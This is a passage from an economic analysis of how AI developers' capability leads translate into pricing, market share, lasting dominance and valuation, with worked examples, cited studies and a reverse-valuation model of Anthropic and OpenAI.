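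This record comes from a period when developers' leads were small and brief. A developer with a much larger lead might charge more for its new model and keep selling the old one at the old price. A developer can also earn more per task without changing its prices, because customers pay by the token and some models use many more tokens than others on the same task. An appraiser should forecast price and usage separately, and should include one case in which A raises its price and another in which it doesn't.

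### Free and tied rivals

If a free open-weight model is available, customers compare every paid model with it, so the appraiser subtracts its quality from both *s*1 and *s*2 and uses the same formulas. A free model of quality 0.5 lowers A's revenue after the jump by 10%, from 0.294 to 0.264. It lowers B's by 45%, because B's model is much closer in quality to the free one.

If the open-weight model matches B's quality of 0.9, B can't charge anything. A then collects all the industry's revenue, but it earns 23% less than when B could charge. The same happens if two closed developers tie for second place and undercut each other down to cost.

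Work from the Toulouse School of Economics describes a similar split among customers. Those who get little value from AI take the cheap open model, while those who get a lot stay with the premium closed model. Its developer does best by cutting prices for customers in between.

Actual customers have been slower to adopt open models than this would suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, but accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. The index may miss differences in quality, or customers may distrust open models for reasons such as privacy or lack of support. An appraiser who treats an open model as equal to B because it has the same score would probably underestimate what A and B can charge.

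### Serving costs

If A's better model costs more to run, A can pass on only part of the extra cost, because it would lose sales to B if it tried to pass on all of it. Suppose serving a customer costs each developer 0.05 before the jump. A's profit rises 7.2-fold if its new model costs the same to run, and 5.5-fold if it costs four times as much. In the second case, A's higher price covers about 57% of the extra cost, and the rest comes out of its margin.

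### Too little computing capacity

Bertrand competition assumes that either developer could take all of the other's customers. A developer with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting its rival, so prices can stay well above cost even when two models are equally good.

Scarce capacity also changes how much a jump is worth. Suppose A and B can each serve only 30% of customers, and each charges the highest price at which it can still sell all its capacity. Serving costs are again zero.

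| | A's price | B's price | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump (qualities 1 and 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| After the jump (qualities 1.8 and 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.297 | 0.108 |

After the jump, A earns about as much from 30% of customers as it would from 57% if capacity were plentiful. But its revenue is only 2.3 times what it was before, not seven times, because the shortage was already keeping prices high. B loses nothing, since A has no capacity to serve B's customers. In a shortage, A may gain more from additional chips than from improving its model further.

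A shortage also makes it safer for a rival to match A's quality. *Relaxing Quality Differentiation through Capacity Limitation* (Wauthy and Boccard, 2016) found that a newcomer facing an established firm with a high-quality product and plenty of capacity tends to avoid a price war by staying small, and doesn't need to offer a worse product. Moonshot was in a similar position with Kimi K3, though a chip shortage forced it to stay small.

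Spare capacity at the trailing developer has the opposite effect, lowering the most that the leader can charge. A developer like Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity, so if it loses customers to a rival's jump, it is better off selling the idle capacity cheaply than leaving it unused. Its cost in the limit-pricing formula is then only the small additional expense of running chips it is already paying for. An appraiser should therefore estimate how much capacity both developers will have during the lead.

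### Tasks that don't need the better model

Many tasks gain nothing from a better model once the existing one does them well enough. Suppose that in the main example, quality above 1 adds no value for 60% of the market. A keeps selling its old model for those tasks and sells its new one for the other 40%. Its profit rises 3.4-fold, about half the increase it would get if every customer needed the new model.

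In December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, the best available model scored above 0.7 on the intelligence index, but about 90% of usage went to models that scored 0.6 or less. The models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those used for translation scored 0.32. A jump in capability should therefore raise prices and sales much more in programming than in translation.

Companies that use several models can send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Suppose a customer has 100 tasks. A's model is worth $6 more per task than B's on ten of them, $1 more on thirty and nothing more on the other sixty. If the customer must choose one model for everything, A can charge up to $90 more than B in total. If the customer can divide the tasks and A charges the same premium for each, A can collect at most $60 extra, by charging a $6 premium and getting only the first ten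 tasks. A's share of the tasks falls from 100% to 10%, but its premium revenue falls by only a third.

It is unclear how many companies route tasks between models. Demirer and colleagues studied companies' use of AI models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still put more than 90% of their usage through a single model, which suggests they were mainly trying out alternatives. We can learn little about competition between developers from these figures, because nearly all of the most widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's. The figures are also a year and a half old, and routing may have become more common since.

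Customers may also disagree about which model is better. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every category of use, and that models with similar scores were often the favourites for different purposes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, points out that when customers prefer different models, a developer without the most capable one can still charge more than cost. The simplified model may overstate how much business A takes from a rival whose model suits certain kinds of work, because it assumes that everyone would choose A's model if the prices were equal.

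### How much customers respond to price

The usual measure of price sensitivity is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from 32,539 daily observations of companies hosting open-weight models on OpenRouter. A simple comparison across models gave a misleading −0.55, because better models tend to have both higher prices and higher sales. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08, or −1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts. At −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue.

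These numbers don't apply directly to developer A. They come from customers choosing between sellers of the same model, but a customer who wants A's model has no equally close substitute. Some of the response to price also comes from OpenRouter's software, which selects hosts for customers partly by price. The estimates cover short-run price changes, while a large, lasting fall in price may lead companies to find new uses for AI.

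In their main estimate, Zhang and colleagues compared different models using data up to May 2026 and found a price elasticity of about −0.7 for a typical model. At that elasticity, a developer could charge more, sell less and still take in more money, which is hard to reconcile with profit-maximising prices. They suspect the estimate is too close to zero because expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. Toulouse School of Economics suggests that developers may also be charging less than they could in order to grow. Zhang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about −0.9 from what happened after developers changed their list prices, and between −1.4 and −1.9 by working backwards from developers' profit margins.

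Customers also differ widely in how they respond to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, reports that total demand changes little with price. It also reports that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for the best models, while hobbyists and some software developers quickly move to cheaper ones.

### From a seven-month lead to a price

These estimates can convert a lead in months into a rough price or market share. Zhang and colleagues measured capability in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the best models improved by about one standard deviation a year. The 7.2-month jump from the earlier example therefore equals about 0.6 standard deviations.

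An advantage of that size would multiply a small market share by about five if prices stayed the same. For example, a model's share of usage would rise from 5% to about 22%. The effect depends heavily on the type of work. Based on separate estimates for each category, the multiplier is about 6.5 in programming and only 1.4 in trivia.

A could instead raise its price until its share fell back to where it started. With a price sensitivity of 2, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues consider, it could charge about 2.3 times as much. With their main estimate of 0.69, it could charge nearly 12 times as much, but that figure isn't believable because they suspect 0.69 is too low. An appraiser should use a multiple near 2.3 and treat it as a rough guide, since no developer in the data had a lead this large for long.

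### How quickly customers switch

Customers move to a better model over weeks or months. Zhang and colleagues estimated that half of the eventual shift happens within about five and a half weeks, and two thirds within about two months. The typical leading model loses half its share of revenue in the 12 weeks after its launch period. This takes nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play. In translation, they found no decline over the first year.

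Sales figures from the first few weeks after a jump can lead investors to underestimate how much a better model hurts its rivals. Demirer and colleagues tracked usage for 20 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost all of the new model's growth came from customers leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's and Google's models barely lost any usage. But Zhang and colleagues found that over a full year, newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the share that a leading model lost.

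These speeds come from customers who chose a marketplace that makes switching easy. Companies that negotiate large contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model before relying on it. Consumer apps don't appear either, but their developers usually switch all users to the new model on the day of release.

Slow switching mostly delays A's extra revenue. Suppose A's lead lasts five and a half months, and every five and a half weeks, half of the customers who prefer A's model but haven't yet switched move to it. During the lead, A collects about 68% of the extra revenue it would have collected if they had all switched at once. If B then catches up and the same customers drift back at the same pace, A collects the other 32% after its lead has ended. If B overtakes A instead, customers leave faster and A never receives some of that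 money.

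## Whether a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance

A lead that soon ends adds little to a developer's value, but one that helps it win the next lead is worth far more. Economists call it increasing dominance when the leading company keeps pulling further ahead, and leapfrogging when the lead keeps passing from one company to another. Either can happen in theory, and much depends on which company has more to gain from the next advance.

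### Which developer would pay more for the next model

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) models two companies that bid for a series of patents, each on a better technology than the last. The higher bidder takes the lead, even if it was far behind. Bids stand for research spending, so the model assumes that the company willing to spend more wins each patent.

A should bid up to the difference between its profit if it wins and its profit if B wins. B's limit works the same way. Rearranging the two limits shows that A outbids B when

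A's profit + B's profit if A wins > A's profit + B's profit if B wins.

The leader stays ahead if the two companies' combined profits are higher when they are far apart than when they are close together, and the laggard overtakes if the reverse is true. Vickers proved that the laggard wins every race in the series if combined profits are always higher when the companies are close.

The simplified pricing model from the previous section can supply the profits. Let A's model have a quality of 1 and B's 0.9, and let them compete for a new model with a quality of 1.8:

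| | Combined profit if A wins | Combined profit if B wins | A's highest bid | B's highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful computing capacity | 0.331 | 0.307 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| Each can serve only 30% of customers | 0.405 | 0.408 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

When capacity is plentiful, A would bid 10% more than B. Prices would be lower if B won, because B would face competition from A's existing model, which is a slightly closer substitute for the new model than B's existing model is. When capacity is scarce, prices stay high however similar the models are, and B would bid more than A, but by less than 2%. With so small a difference, the better research team would probably win in practice.

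Vickers found the same pattern more generally, with intense price competition tending to favour the leader in the next race and gentler competition tending to produce leapfrogging. An appraiser who expects a price war after a jump shouldn't assume that it will also help the laggard catch up.

A leader with no close rival may have less reason to invest, because its next product mostly replaces sales of its current one. Vickers reworked a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum in which one company holds the whole market until a challenger makes the next advance. In his version, each new product earns the same monopoly profit as the last, so the incumbent does no research. An AI developer that can charge more for a better model has more reason to invest than this incumbent, but the same effect still weakens A's incentive in any part of the market it has already won.

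### Why leaders often invest more

Companies also compete by improving their products in small steps, rather than bidding for one prize. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) examines when a leader would invest more than a laggard in this kind of competition. A leader usually has more customers, so it earns more from the same improvement. In the previous section's main example, A served 57% of customers after its jump and B served 29%. If prices and sales stayed the same, a research advance that cut the cost of serving each customer by one cent would be worth about twice as much to A as to B.

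In Athey and Schmutzler's model, the leader invests more than the laggard if better rivals reduce the return on a company's own research and further progress doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs the laggard. It is doubtful whether AI meets the second condition, because the leader has to discover how to improve on the best model in the world, while the laggard can train on the leader's outputs (distillation) and already knows that the leader's result is possible. Athey and Schmutzler also point out that a radically different technology can make the leader's experience useless, which lets the laggard gain more ground for the same money.

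Research costs can also change the outcome. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds that the gap between two companies tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits after research costs. In some of its simulations, though, the laggard worked harder even when every other effect favoured the leader. *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1987) examines products that differ in quality and derives one condition under which the leader keeps its position and another under which it loses it. Knowing that one AI model is better than another is therefore not enough to predict whether its developer will keep the lead.

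Vickers describes work with Christopher Harris in which a company stops competing once its rival is far enough ahead. The gap required depends on how much each company values winning, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficient its research is. With the same gap, B might give up on a market worth $10 billion a year but keep competing for one worth $1 trillion. AI developers and their investors mostly expect a market closer to the larger figure, so B would probably compete for a long time if it could keep raising money.

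*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models competition among AI developers specifically. Each developer pays to improve its AI models in several areas, such as mathematics and coding, and wants them to beat rivals' models as often as possible. The paper identifies when diminishing returns to investment make performance converge. This analysis may fit competition over a mature skill better than a sudden jump, since a jump can open up a new skill in which returns haven't begun to diminish.

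### When this year's profit buys part of next year's lead

A can spend the profits from its lead on research that extends it. Meanwhile, rivals copy and catch up. If both effects are proportional to the lead,

next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 − share that rivals close + share that A buys back).

Say that each month of lead earns A an extra $2 billion a year, that A spends half of this on additional research, and that each additional $1 billion extends next year's lead by 0.3 months. A then buys back 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 months for every month of lead it has. Starting from 7.2 months, with invented figures for the rivals:

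| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals close 50% a year | 7.2 months | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Rivals close 20% a year | 7.2 months | 7.9 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Rivals close 20% a year, and A can buy back at most one month a year | 7.2 months | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

A's lead grows when A's spending adds more to it than rivals' catching up removes. In the last row, a shortage of chips or good ideas limits what A can do with its money, and the lead shrinks towards five months. A could then stay ahead for many years without extending its lead. Forecasters tend to overlook this possibility and consider only leads that disappear or grow without limit.

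Reinvesting to prolong the lead isn't always worthwhile for A's shareholders. In the first row, if A did no additional research, its lead would halve every year and earn $28.8 billion in total. With the research, the lead would earn $72 billion, or $36 billion after research spending. But the additional money comes later, so at a discount rate of 15%, the lead is worth $20.6 billion with the research and $22.2 billion without it.

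The formula also assumes that B can't match A's extra research by raising money from investors. If B can, A's profits give it a much smaller lead. A capability jump therefore threatens B most if it also causes investors to stop funding B.

### Forces that could tip the market

One developer could also come to dominate the market for reasons unrelated to any single research race. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, hoping to become the survivor. Most gave up, and the few that remained made large profits.

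Fixed training costs are the clearest similarity. A developer can spread them over all its customers and many kinds of work. As leading models get more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. If customers spent $100 billion a year, serving them took 15% of this, and each developer needed $20 billion a year for research (about what Anthropic was spending on research computing in the first half of 2026), four equal developers could cover their costs. There would be room for only two if revenue doubled while research costs tripled, but for six if revenue tripled while research costs doubled.

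Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether spending on computing for leading AI systems or the market for those systems would grow faster. They cite an estimate that this spending had grown about threefold a year over the previous 15 years. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that in 2025, but part of the increase may have been taken from rivals. If a jump in capability moves revenue from one developer to another without enlarging the market, the developer that loses revenue will find it harder to pay for its next model.

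User data could create another advantage, because more users produce more feedback, which a developer can use to improve its model and attract still more users. However, Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvements in AI models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour a laggard if each additional batch adds much less than the one before. Private data may matter more. Google can train on material from YouTube, for example, and many publishers now block the programs that developers use to collect web pages, so a new developer can't simply gather what earlier ones did.

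ChatGPT's users gain little directly when other people join, unlike members of a social network, so the network effects that made many platforms dominant are weak here. Habit does more to preserve a lead, because satisfied users often don't try another product, which makes it much harder for a rival to win them over.

Skilled researchers prefer employers that have other good researchers and enough computing power for ambitious experiments. Korinek and Vipra note that a new developer often has to pay a premium to hire researchers away from the leaders, though it also gets some of the leaders' knowledge that way.

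Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production and sale, mainly helps the largest technology companies. Google designs its own AI chips and puts its models into products that people already use, such as Gmail. Microsoft also builds AI models into its office software. An independent developer that relies on these companies for chips or customers is more exposed, because they could favour their own models. If Google made the jump, it could offer the new model to its existing users without first having to attract new ones.

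### Recursive self-improvement

If A's model is good at AI research, it can also create a more direct feedback loop by helping A build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let a leader keep pulling ahead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, AI would do all the research and the leader could become a monopoly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives evidence that part of this loop already exists. In May, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more useful work. In a March survey of 130 people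 on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude also does well when given a clear research goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times as fast.

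In another experiment, Claude-based agents tried to get a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

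Choosing what to work on is harder for AI models. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models may often correct a researcher's mistakes while having worse judgment than the researcher overall.

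Anthropic says that it hasn't reached full recursive self-improvement and that reaching it isn't inevitable. It thinks AI will probably automate much of the work while people continue to set the direction. The steps that AI doesn't speed up then limit the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Suppose AI can speed up 80% of research work and the other 20% takes as long as before. If A's tools do the first part 100 times as fast, A's research as a whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) = 4.8 times as fast. If B's tools do it only ten times as fast, B's research still becomes 3.6 times as fast. A's tenfold lead in tool speed therefore makes its research only about a third faster than B's.

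Suppose developer A starts 7.2 months ahead of developer B, measured at the old pace of progress. At its new pace, B could match A's current model in two months. But A is improving faster than B, and after a year the gap has tripled to 22 months of progress at the old pace. B would then need a little over six months to match A's newest model, so A's lead in calendar time is still shorter than the original 7.2 months, despite its much larger advantage in capability. If both developers had B's tools, the gap in capability would stay at its original size and B would always be two months behind, because faster research at every developer shortens each model's lead.

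Computing power may matter more than better tools. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, the speed of progress depends almost entirely on how much computing power is available and how efficiently AI uses it. A rival with a slightly worse model but twice as many chips could run more experiments and overtake A. Self-improvement might also slow because chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough, or because new ideas become harder to find.

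A's rivals are also working on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI has published its own findings and concerns about it. If A sells its model, rivals may use it for their own research. A could protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but it would give up revenue meanwhile. An appraiser shouldn't credit A with both the full research advantage of a secret model and the full revenue from selling it.

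Safety concerns might also interrupt the loop. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A general pause would give A longer to earn money from its current model but delay its next one. A developer that kept going could take the lead.

### What keeps rivals in the market

Customers can limit A's power by using several suppliers, which marketplaces like OpenRouter make easy. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that usage has become more dispersed across developers.

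Switching is harder for a company that has built its systems around one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats what customers learn from working with a particular model as a switching cost. Instructions that work well with developer A's model may work badly with developer B's, even if B's is equally capable. This protects A only partly, because some adaptations also stop working properly when A updates its own model, and a customer that has to redo the work anyway has a good opportunity to try B.

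Cloud platforms make it easier for customers to leave a leading developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models alongside other developers' models, so a customer can often change developer without changing cloud provider. The platforms also benefit from keeping several developers in business, because they can then negotiate better terms with each one. On the other hand, a new developer can reach many business customers quickly through the same platforms, and a developer whose capability jumps can use them to expand fast.

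A new developer with a great deal of money can sometimes catch up with the leaders quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could compete for the lead. The cost of entry has risen a lot since 2024, when they made that argument.

Profits can also stay concentrated even as the technology spreads. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies a 1986 theory by the economist David Teece. In this theory, an innovator's profits depend on how well it can prevent copying and on who controls the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to turn its idea into a successful product. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after patents on its formulation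 expired, partly because of their brands and distribution.

For AI, Azoulay and colleagues identify six complementary assets:

- computing systems for training models
- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for testing models
- private training data
- improvements that come from users' feedback

They expect secrecy and patents to fail in the long run, and cite the leak of the parameters of Meta's Llama model in March 2023. Other groups released many improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, startups and universities had built 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and copying Llama didn't give anyone the other parts of those companies' businesses.

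Azoulay and colleagues therefore predict a market with a few large companies, probably including today's technology giants. A new developer with an excellent model and nothing else would be at a disadvantage. This suggests that the value of a jump depends on who makes it. Google already has chips, data and distribution. A small developer might need so long to acquire them that Google could match its model first. Anthropic and OpenAI are somewhere in between, since they have many customers but depend heavily on other companies' computing.

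### Leads and revenue from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had the largest early lead. At the end of 2023, its own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which also used OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30%. Google had 7%. In a draft circulated in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra wrote that a single model, GPT-4, had a significant technological lead.

By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's technological lead had nearly disappeared, but Korinek and Vipra judged that it still had a significant lead in users and revenue. Sixteen developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. When a rival took first place, OpenAI repeatedly released an update that won it back.

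Anthropic was only fourth on that ranking, but its revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, largely because of its coding products. An investor who relied on the ranking would have missed this growth. A developer could grow very quickly without the best all-round model, as long as it was strong in work that customers would pay a lot for.

The lead then passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47% in 2026, which Mowshowitz attributed to stronger competition from OpenAI.

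Anthropic's growth slowed less sharply in dollars than in percentage terms. It added about $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third, a decline of just over a fifth. Growing by another 144% would have required third-quarter revenue of about $28 billion. A slowdown was likely at that size even without a stronger OpenAI, and Anthropic may also have been running out of new customers or computing capacity. Its total revenue kept rising, so this isn't a case of a leader collapsing after a rival overtakes it.

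OpenAI clearly recovered in capability, but it may not have taken Anthropic's customers, since both developers can gain revenue at once when the market is growing this fast. Showing that it did would require OpenAI's revenue for the same quarters and some evidence of where its new customers came from.

The record fits leapfrogging among a few well-funded developers better than increasing dominance by one. It also shows that a developer's revenue can keep growing for some time after it loses the technological lead, so a forecast that cuts A's sales back to their old level on the day B catches up is probably too pessimistic.

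### Comparing revenue from cloud sales

An appraiser comparing two developers' revenue should first check whether each reports cloud sales gross or net. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20, the developer is left with $80 under either method. It records $100 in sales and a $20 cost if it reports gross revenue, but only $80 in sales if it reports net revenue.

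Comparing one developer's gross revenue with another's net revenue, which excludes the share kept by sales platforms, can reverse their ranking. For example, developers A and B might each make half of their sales, measured at customers' prices, through platforms that keep 20%. If A reports $17 billion gross and B reports $16 billion net, B is the larger company, because its customers paid about $17.8 billion. A's net revenue would be $15.3 billion.

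The choice between reporting gross and net revenue also affects profit margins. If A and B each have $4 billion of free cash flow, A's margin is 23.5% on its gross revenue and B's is 25% on its net revenue. Part of that difference comes from the accounting. An appraiser who applies B's margin to A's gross revenue will overvalue A. Growth rates are safer to compare, but only while the share of sales made through cloud platforms stays roughly constant.

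### Why a larger jump could turn out differently

Developers that led in the past had little chance to extend their lead by reinvesting profit. The whole generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI couldn't have funded today's research from what it earned then. It relied on investors, who also gave its rivals enough money to catch up. Leading developers now have much more revenue to reinvest, although their costs are also much higher.

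AI has been doing a large share of developers' programming for only a year or two. The leads of 2023 and 2024 ended before any developer could gain much from having a better AI to do its research. Those leads are therefore weak evidence of whether using AI to improve AI would favour the leader, particularly if AI learned to choose research directions as well as people do.

No leading developer has recently fallen so far behind that its investors had good reason to give up. In 2024, a trailing developer could tell investors that it was a few months behind and would soon catch up, and it was often right. A developer that fell further behind every month would find it much harder to raise tens of billions of dollars.

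An appraiser can look for signs of whether A's lead will last soon after a jump, before annual revenue is very informative. If B's next model closes a large part of the gap and B can still raise money on reasonable terms, A's lead is probably temporary. If the gap between their newest models widens over two or three releases, and B starts cutting its research budget or giving up chip contracts, the appraiser should take the possibility of lasting dominance much more seriously. A's market share in the first few months is a weaker sign, because it would rise in either case.

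## What today's valuations require in future revenue

A capability jump raises the value of a developer's shares only if it brings in more money than investors already expect. An appraiser therefore has to work out what investors expect, usually through a reverse valuation, which starts from the current price and solves for the future revenue that would justify it. If Anthropic's current price already requires $2 trillion of revenue in 2036, a jump that produces exactly that much gives shareholders no windfall.

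### Prices and revenue since 2025

Peterson collected the financing rounds that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced up to May 2026. That November, Anthropic went public at $83 per share (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and OpenAI closed the first part of a private round (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). OpenAI's latest revenue figure comes from *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

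| Date | Developer | New money | Headline value | Revenue run rate | Value ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | not announced | – |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | about $24 billion | 36 |
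| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | under 21 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | near $70 billion | 18 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $79.4 billion | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The last run rate is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*), which would lower the final ratio to about 19. Small differences between the two companies mean little, because they may count cloud sales differently.

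AP's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026) notes that Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering. Existing owners sold the rest and kept the money. Some reports say the offering raised $81.3 billion, but that figure includes the shares sold by existing owners.

Anthropic's headline valuation rose about eightfold in 14 months, while its revenue run rate rose more than 13-fold. So investors were paying less for each dollar of current revenue at the end of that period, even though the total price looked more extreme.

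### Why the headline value can mislead

Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 10% of a developer, with a right to get that money back before other owners receive anything. The headline value is $100 billion. If the company is later sold for $60 billion, the investor gets $10 billion, whereas a 10% stake would fetch $6 billion if all the shares were ordinary. The investor paid partly for this protection, so applying the price of a preferred share to every share overstates what the company was worth.

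Some investors also sell computing to the developers they invest in. Peterson points out that they may profit from those sales as well as from their shares, so they can afford to pay more for the shares than other investors can. Google and Nvidia were among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock alongside the public offering.

The number of shares counted matters even more. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading. At that price, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) valued the company at $1.27 trillion, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Both figures are correct. The smaller one includes only existing shares, about 13.09 billion according to *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh). The larger one implies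 about 18 billion because it also includes options, share awards and other securities that could become shares later.

Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other awards. The options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. Exercising all of them would bring the company only about $5 billion, so the options dilute existing owners almost as much as free shares would.

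A reverse valuation should normally use the larger share count, since the extra shares will also have a claim on future cash. This count slightly overstates dilution because some employees will leave before their awards vest. Mixing the two counts causes a much larger error. For example, an appraiser who values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and divides by 13.09 billion shares gets $115 a share instead of $83.

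### Peterson's calculation

Peterson treats the headline price as the value of the business and asks what revenue in year ten would justify it. Revenue begins at the current run rate and grows by the same percentage each year:

revenue in year *t* = starting revenue × (year-ten revenue ÷ starting revenue)^(*t* ÷ 10).

The free cash flow margin begins at −10% and rises in a straight line to its mature level:

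margin in year *t* = −10% + (mature margin + 10%) × *t* ÷ 10.

If the mature margin is 25%, the margin is −6.5% in year one, just above zero in year three and 7.5% in year five. Each year's revenue multiplied by its margin gives that year's free cash flow. After year ten, cash flow grows by 2% a year forever, so with a discount rate *r* the terminal value at the end of year ten is

year-ten revenue × mature margin × 1.02 ÷ (*r* − 0.02).

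The last step is to discount all of these amounts to the present, add them up, and adjust year-ten revenue until the total equals the price. A spreadsheet can find that revenue figure by trial and error.

Peterson used OpenAI's March valuation ($852 billion) and Anthropic's May valuation ($965 billion). With a 15% discount rate and a 25% mature margin, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten to justify its valuation and Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion, for a total of $2.79 trillion. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic's by 41%. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the two would need a total of only $733 billion, which would take growth of 31% a year for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic.

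Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumptions | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% mature margin | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $1.21 trillion |
| Mature margin of 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| Both of these changes | $0.73 trillion |
| Mature margin of 15% | $4.85 trillion |
| No growth after year ten | $3.16 trillion |
| Negative cash flow for five years and none in year six | $3.07 trillion |
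| Terminal value cut by half | $4.56 trillion |
| Businesses worth 75% of the headline price | $2.07 trillion |

The discount rate has the largest effect of any plausible change. Halving the terminal value is the most relevant test for an industry whose leader keeps changing, because it represents a developer whose position weakens after 2036. About three quarters of the value in the first row comes from after year ten, so the developers would need much more revenue before then to make up for losing half of that later value.

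Doubling a company's starting revenue lowers the future revenue its valuation requires by only 2% to 3%, because most of the added revenue comes in years when margins are negative or thin. Current sales still matter to investors, since a company that already has $70 billion of revenue is much more likely to reach $1 trillion than one with $24 billion.

OpenAI's early results could also be far worse than the model assumes. In the first row, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over its first five years. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI projected a $278 billion deficit for 2026 to 2030. When Peterson put that deficit into the model, the revenue OpenAI needed in year ten rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

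### Anthropic at $1.5 trillion

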